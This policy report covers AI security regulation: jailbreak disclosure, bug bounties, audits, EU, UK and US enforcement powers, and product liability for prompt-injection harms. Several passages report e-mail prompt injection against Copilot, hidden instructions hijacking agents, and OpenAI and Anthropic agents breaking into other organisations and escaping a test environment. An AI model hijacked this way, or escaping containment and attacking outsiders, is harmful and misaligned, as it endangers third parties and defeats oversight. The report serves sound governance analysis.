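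When one attack works on several products, researchers should warn all affected companies before publishing. But a leak becomes more likely as more people learn about the attack, and everyone else has to wait for the slowest company. Waiting helps less with an open-weight model, because old copies remain vulnerable after the developer releases a better version. A sensible compromise is to publish the type of attack, the products tested and the success rates early, but withhold the attack's exact wording until the companies have had a fixed period to respond.

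Musser and colleagues also report uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. Someone whose sunglasses confuse a facial recognition system may be attacking it or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun. The definition the workshop used covers any condition that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A weakness that lets a hidden instruction steal files clearly fits, but one that lets a jailbreak produce a rude poem fits only if the developer's content rules count as a security policy.

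The workshop's evidence dates from 2022 and is now old. Known attacks had mostly taken place in research settings, and participants thought that an attack on one version of a model might not transfer to others. The results from the 2025 agent competition make that second point much less reassuring. The workshop's advice that companies using AI should arrange to share information about attacks is less outdated.

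### Vulnerability databases and rewards

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. A companion scoring system ranks flaws by severity. An AI system's vulnerability to hidden instructions can receive a CVE number when it affects a particular product. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a single e-mail could make the assistant leak internal data. The flaw was numbered CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

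Jailbreaks don't fit standard vulnerability records as well as software flaws do. A typical record identifies a product and the affected versions, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, succeed only some of the time, and stop working after an unannounced update. A useful record would describe the method, list the models tested with dates and success rates, and link to later variations. Access would also need to be restricted, because a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers.

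Reward programmes, or bug bounties, pay outsiders who report flaws privately. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological and similar weapons. Google's AI programme, launched that October, paid for reports of attacks that make a product leak data or take harmful actions, but not for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text. Excluding these jailbreaks keeps the number of claims manageable, but gives people who find dangerous ones less reason to report them.

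The reward for reporting a jailbreak should at least cover the cost of finding it. By FAR.AI's estimates, a random search for a universal jailbreak would probably cost more than $14,000 on the best-protected models, so few people would do the work for $1,000. The same search would cost about $58 on Grok 4.5. A company that paid $25,000 for every jailbreak of such a weakly protected model would soon run out of money, so it would do better to improve the safeguards first.

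Rewards can also make it harder to warn others. If the contract forbids the finder to tell anyone except the company that pays, its competitors may never hear of the attack. Regulators could let companies set the size of rewards but prohibit terms that stop a finder from informing a CSIRT or another affected developer.

### Keeping reports secret and getting repairs made

Keeping incident reports secret protects unrepaired products, but it also keeps the public from judging how often those products fail. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides for an anonymised annual summary from January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes a similar exemption in New York, where the first summary is due in 2028. Because only a handful of companies are covered, a summary may have to be very vague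 to conceal their identities.

Other states' officials may need the details sooner. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

Each additional recipient makes a report more likely to leak. Companies often have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act before a patch exists, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the resulting collection of unfixed flaws an extraordinary target. A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) may therefore delay sharing a report with other countries in exceptional circumstances. The danger lasts longer for AI products, because someone who steals a report can still exploit a weakness months later if a filter only partly covers it.

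The Cyber Resilience Act sets different timelines for reporting flaws and repairing them. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since September 2026, but most of the law's other obligations, including those on handling vulnerabilities, don't apply until 11 December 2027. Even then, according to Addleshaw Goddard, the duty to handle vulnerabilities will end with a product's support period, while the duty to report will continue. The maker of an office agent that is no longer supported could therefore report an attack on its customers' files to the authorities within 24 hours and have no duty under this law to stop it.

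The Code comes closer to requiring a repair. An incident counts as resolved only once the developer has taken measures to remedy the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risk. Until then, the developer must send the AI Office an update every four weeks. But the Code's definition doesn't specify how to test those measures, so a developer could block one hidden sentence and declare the incident resolved. If the final report had to include the results of a new attack on the repaired system, with a stated budget and reworded versions of the original instruction, the AI Office could tell whether the developer had fixed the weakness or only blocked that instruction.

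## Checking compliance and penalising failure

Authorities need ways to check everyday safeguards as well as repairs. Suppose a chatbot company promises to suspend an account within ten minutes of detecting a jailbreak. Officials could read the company's written procedure, have an auditor compare it with the logs, station an examiner in the company's offices, or open an account and try jailbreaks on a Sunday night.

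### Four ways to check a safeguard

| Method | What it reveals | What a company could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company planned and says it did | Tests it left out and problems nobody wrote down |
| Audit | Whether the records match the company's promises | Weaknesses outside the agreed scope |
| Resident examiner | How staff make decisions, including decisions about unreleased models | Conversations and projects the examiner doesn't know about |
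| The authority's own attack test | Whether attackers with a stated budget can break the version they receive | Differences between that version and the public one |

Documents cost the least to check. They also put the company's account of events on record, so the company can be penalised separately if that account is false. But a regulator won't learn from a well-written procedure that nobody watches the alerts at night.

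An auditor can look for such gaps in the records, usually by taking a sample. Suppose the company has logged 200 jailbreaks and invented the suspension times for five of them. The chance that an auditor who checks 20 random entries picks at least one of the five is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196) ≈ 0.41

or 41 percent. For a 90 percent chance, the auditor would have to check 74 entries. The auditor would then still have to recognise the invented entry as false, and no log contains the jailbreaks that the company failed to detect.

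American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. An examiner stationed at an AI company could notice that nobody is working the night shift or that managers overrule the safety team. However, an examiner who spends years at one company may start to think like its staff or hope for a job there. Regulators can rotate examiners between companies, but each rotation sends someone who knows one developer's secrets to inspect a competitor.

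Only an attack test checks the safeguard itself. A company could cheat by giving the testers a version with stricter filters, or by watching the government's accounts more closely than other accounts. The authority can guard against this by buying ordinary subscriptions under another name and repeating some of the attacks. Companies can also supply the wrong version by mistake. A configuration problem kept the UK AI Security Institute from verifying OpenAI's final repairs to GPT-5.5.

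### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) lists the Commission's main powers: demanding documents (Article 91), evaluating models (Article 92), ordering corrective measures (Article 93) and imposing fines (Article 101). Corrective measures can include restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it, though a recall wouldn't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

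The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks or when the documents it has obtained are insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure, including technical access and the selection of independent experts (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

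The law firm CMS noted that the draft of that regulation allowed the Commission to require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Testers with the weights could find out how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. But a copy on a government server would give thieves another target, so running such tests on the developer's machines would be safer.

The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach (Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*), so a successful jailbreak doesn't prove that the developer broke the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When setting the amount, the Commission takes into account commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice (European Commission's *Article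 101*).

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have more time, with full enforcement starting in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the strictest duties cover 5 to 15 companies, as the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed, the unit has about two to seven people per company. Teams that size would struggle to run long attack tests on every new release.

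Outsiders can help by reporting problems. Gao describes a complaints tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee can reveal a test that managers left out of the file, which an official reading the file would probably never discover. The EU has already been late to learn of one serious incident. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another firm.

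### The AI Office's wider authority over products

Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems that come from the same corporate group as their model. The European Union made exceptions for several sensitive uses, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

The AI Office therefore supervises an e-mail agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises an identical agent from a start-up that pays to use the model. If one hidden instruction hijacks both agents, two authorities may investigate the same weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division of responsibility and could delay intervention. Many countries were also slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their single point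 of contact.

A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office has broken the rules can ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if attackers are already exploiting a related weakness.

The AI Office can ask these companies for information through a simple request or a formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must reply to a formal decision. The AI Office can also order access to a system, require a company to preserve its data, and appoint outside experts and auditors.

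Its inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but only on premises in the EU. A developer's safety team may work in San Francisco, so remote inspections and orders for system access will often be more useful than a visit to its Dublin office.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as having outsiders test every new version of its agent by attacking it. If the AI Office accepts the commitments, they become binding and the case closes, though the Office can reopen it if the company breaks them. This can get a product fixed faster than years of litigation would. But nobody then decides whether the company broke the law, which leaves victims with less to rely on in court.

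### Fines by type of breach

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| AI Act: a prohibited practice, such as selling an undressing app | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act: breaking the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15 once it applies | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: giving an authority false information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% |
| AI Act: breaking the duties for general-purpose models, refusing access or giving false information about a model | €15 million or 3% |
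| Cyber Resilience Act: failing to report an exploited vulnerability | €15 million or 2.5% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

Large companies face the higher of the two EU figures, while small and medium-sized firms face the lower one for the first three breaches in the table. The 2026 amendment extends the lower figure to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except for prohibited practices. Developers of general-purpose models face the higher figure whatever their size.

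A company that cared only about money would comply if

d × F > G

where d is the chance that an authority discovers and punishes the breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Take a developer with €2 billion in turnover that could save €20 million by leaving its monitoring team understaffed. The maximum fine is €60 million, so the developer would need to expect at least a one-in-three chance of paying it. If the chance were only 10 percent, the fine would have to exceed €200 million. Better inspections can therefore deter as much as higher fines.

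A single SB 53 penalty would cost a company with $2 billion in revenue $1 million, or 0.05 percent of its revenue. Even if the penalty were certain, it wouldn't outweigh a saving of $20 million. This calculation leaves out lost customers and bad publicity, which may worry a developer more than the fine. It also leaves out the Commission's power to restrict a model's sale, which could cost far more than 3 percent of turnover.

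The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order concerning an AI system the Office supervises. The limit is 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. A company with €3.65 billion in annual turnover takes in €10 million a day, so it could owe up to €500,000 for each day it delays. Article 101 provides no such daily penalties for developers of general-purpose models.

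### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the Commission's powers over models began with two accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The agents were carrying out tasks set by their operators and had not been hijacked by criminals.

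*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, describes these and similar incidents over the summer. In one, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In some, the operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards or misconfigured the environment. The minister said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which makes it harder for the companies to claim they were unforeseeable. However, the organisations the agents broke into had also met their own countries' security standards.

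Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, the Office found the documents insufficient and sent requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

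On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission had so far sent only information requests and was still assessing the replies.

The companies may not have broken the AI Act even if their security was poor, because the Act exempts research. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes the two most relevant passages. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which seems a poor fit for a model that a company intends to sell. Recital 97 helps the companies more, because it excludes models used before release solely for "research, development and prototyping activities". Another paragraph of Article 2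 excludes testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is clearly operating outside the laboratory, but its escape hardly counts as real-world testing, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. Similarly, Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if the developer released the model, whether before or after the incidents, than if it never did.

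The Code requires developers to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are often the most valuable ones to steal. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission may have no power to act against a developer that protects those weights poorly.

### What British and American testers can't compel

The UK AI Security Institute has probably attacked more leading models than any other public body, but it depends on developers to give it access. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that the Institute can't compel a company to cooperate or to act on a risk it finds. In 2024, Computer Weekly wrote that a parliamentary committee was concerned about reports that some developers hadn't given the Institute the pre-release access they had promised in November 2023.

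In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when the Center was still called the AI Safety Institute, and promised it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements don't let the Center block a launch.

The House of Commons committee on business and technology examined the British arrangement in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It found ten gaps in Britain's rules. Four of them concern powers that the EU already has in some form:

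| Power | European Commission, over the most capable models | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Can demand it and fine a refusal | Needs the developer's consent |
| Verification of safety claims | Can appoint independent experts | Can test only what developers provide |
| Information about incidents | Developers must report serious ones | Developers choose what to disclose |
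| Stopping a model | Can restrict its sale or recall it | Can only give advice |

The committee also found too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, and too little protection for whistleblowers. It wants Parliament to combine rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and to criminalise misusing models for harm. It says a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. At present, if the Institute considers a model too dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides.

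The government has rejected mandatory testing for now. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned on 6 December that a purely British law could cause the country to lose access to foreign models, including those it needs for its defence. A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release.

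Reynolds's concern is reasonable, because the leading developers are American and Chinese and could survive without British customers. They would find it harder to leave the much larger EU market. But a law that required access for a few weeks of testing would give them far less reason to leave than one that let officials block releases indefinitely. Britain could also require only what companies already do voluntarily for the Institute, which would add little burden for those that cooperate.

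Funding is another limit. Metreweli compared the Institute's £80 million annual budget with more than £2 trillion in global AI spending, a ratio of about £1 to £25,000. Government testing can also go wrong. According to Narayan, the Institute had its own incident over the summer, after giving an agent internet access for a test. It stopped the work, published its findings and is now tightening its security. A law that gave officials access to more dangerous models should hold those officials to the same security rules as the developers.

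### Licences, examiners and mandatory tests

Metreweli compared independent evaluation of AI with the safety checks that manufacturers must complete before selling aircraft or medicines. The comparison supports testing AI before release, but AI systems also need continued supervision after approval. A drug's formula stays the same once approved, while a developer may update a chatbot every few weeks and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

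Microsoft also favours mandatory government testing, which would cost a company of its size relatively little. Mandatory testing would close the gap in access, but the findings would be only advisory if testers had a fixed number of weeks and the law then allowed release regardless of the results.

A licence shifts the burden to the company, which may not proceed until officials agree. The campaign group ControlAI proposes separate licences for developers, for large computing centres, and for companies that build applications on licensed models. Developers would have to submit plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down systems that pose unacceptable risks. Computing centres would have to track their hardware and check their customers.

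ControlAI would require a computing licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100 leading AI chips from 2023. A centre of that size would need

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds

or more than three years at full capacity to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The licence would therefore cover many centres that couldn't train a leading model in any useful time. It could still catch people who run a stolen or open-weight model on rented hardware, but officials would have to process many applications from universities and ordinary businesses.

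Licences are the strongest protection when a release can't be undone, so they suit open-weight models with dangerous abilities better than chatbots that a provider can switch off. They also favour established companies that can afford to wait. Resident examiners don't delay releases, but they need somebody with the power to act on what they find.

The legal power to demand access and stop a release needn't belong to the organisation that runs the tests. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Engineers may be less open with someone who can fine their employer. A separate regulator could hold the legal powers and ask the AI Security Institute to do the testing. But developers would still know that the test findings could be used against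 them, so they would probably still be somewhat less open.

### Suing a company when a criminal exploited the flaw

Fines imposed by the AI Office go to the EU budget, so victims must claim compensation separately. Because the attacker may be anonymous or have no money, the obvious defendant is the company that supplied the product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Suppose a home assistant reads an e-mail containing a hidden instruction, deletes the family's photographs and turns off the heating in January, so that the pipes burst and flood the house. To claim for the damage and the lost data, the family must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

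A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. A successful attack alone doesn't prove a defect, since no product withstands every attack. But if the product was defective, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal who exploited the defect.

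Victims and their families rarely know how an AI system works. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Once Article 15 applies, proof that a system didn't comply with it could help victims as well as regulators.

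Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That will be difficult for prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years. They can also escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market, unless it arose because they failed to supply a necessary security update while the product was under their control.

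The directive leaves out many victims of attacks on AI. Only individuals can claim, so the 40 businesses whose office agent leaked customer files would have to rely on contracts or negligence law. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, though the customers could seek compensation under data protection law. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

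Liability is even harder to establish when a customer uses the system maliciously. If a hacker jailbreaks a chatbot and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient, the patient could argue that people are entitled to expect better safeguards. The developer would answer that the hacker could have used an open-weight model instead, so the chatbot's weak safeguards made no difference. In a negligence case, the developer might also argue that the hacker's crime broke the link between its carelessness and the injury. Courts are less receptive to that argument when the crime is the kind the developer should have guarded against.

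Contracts can shift the cost to companies that had little control over the flaw. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that British law gives powerful developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Under the EU directive, manufacturers can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, and the maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The companies can still agree who finally pays, so a start-up with little bargaining power may end up compensating victims for a flaw that only the model's developer could have fixed.
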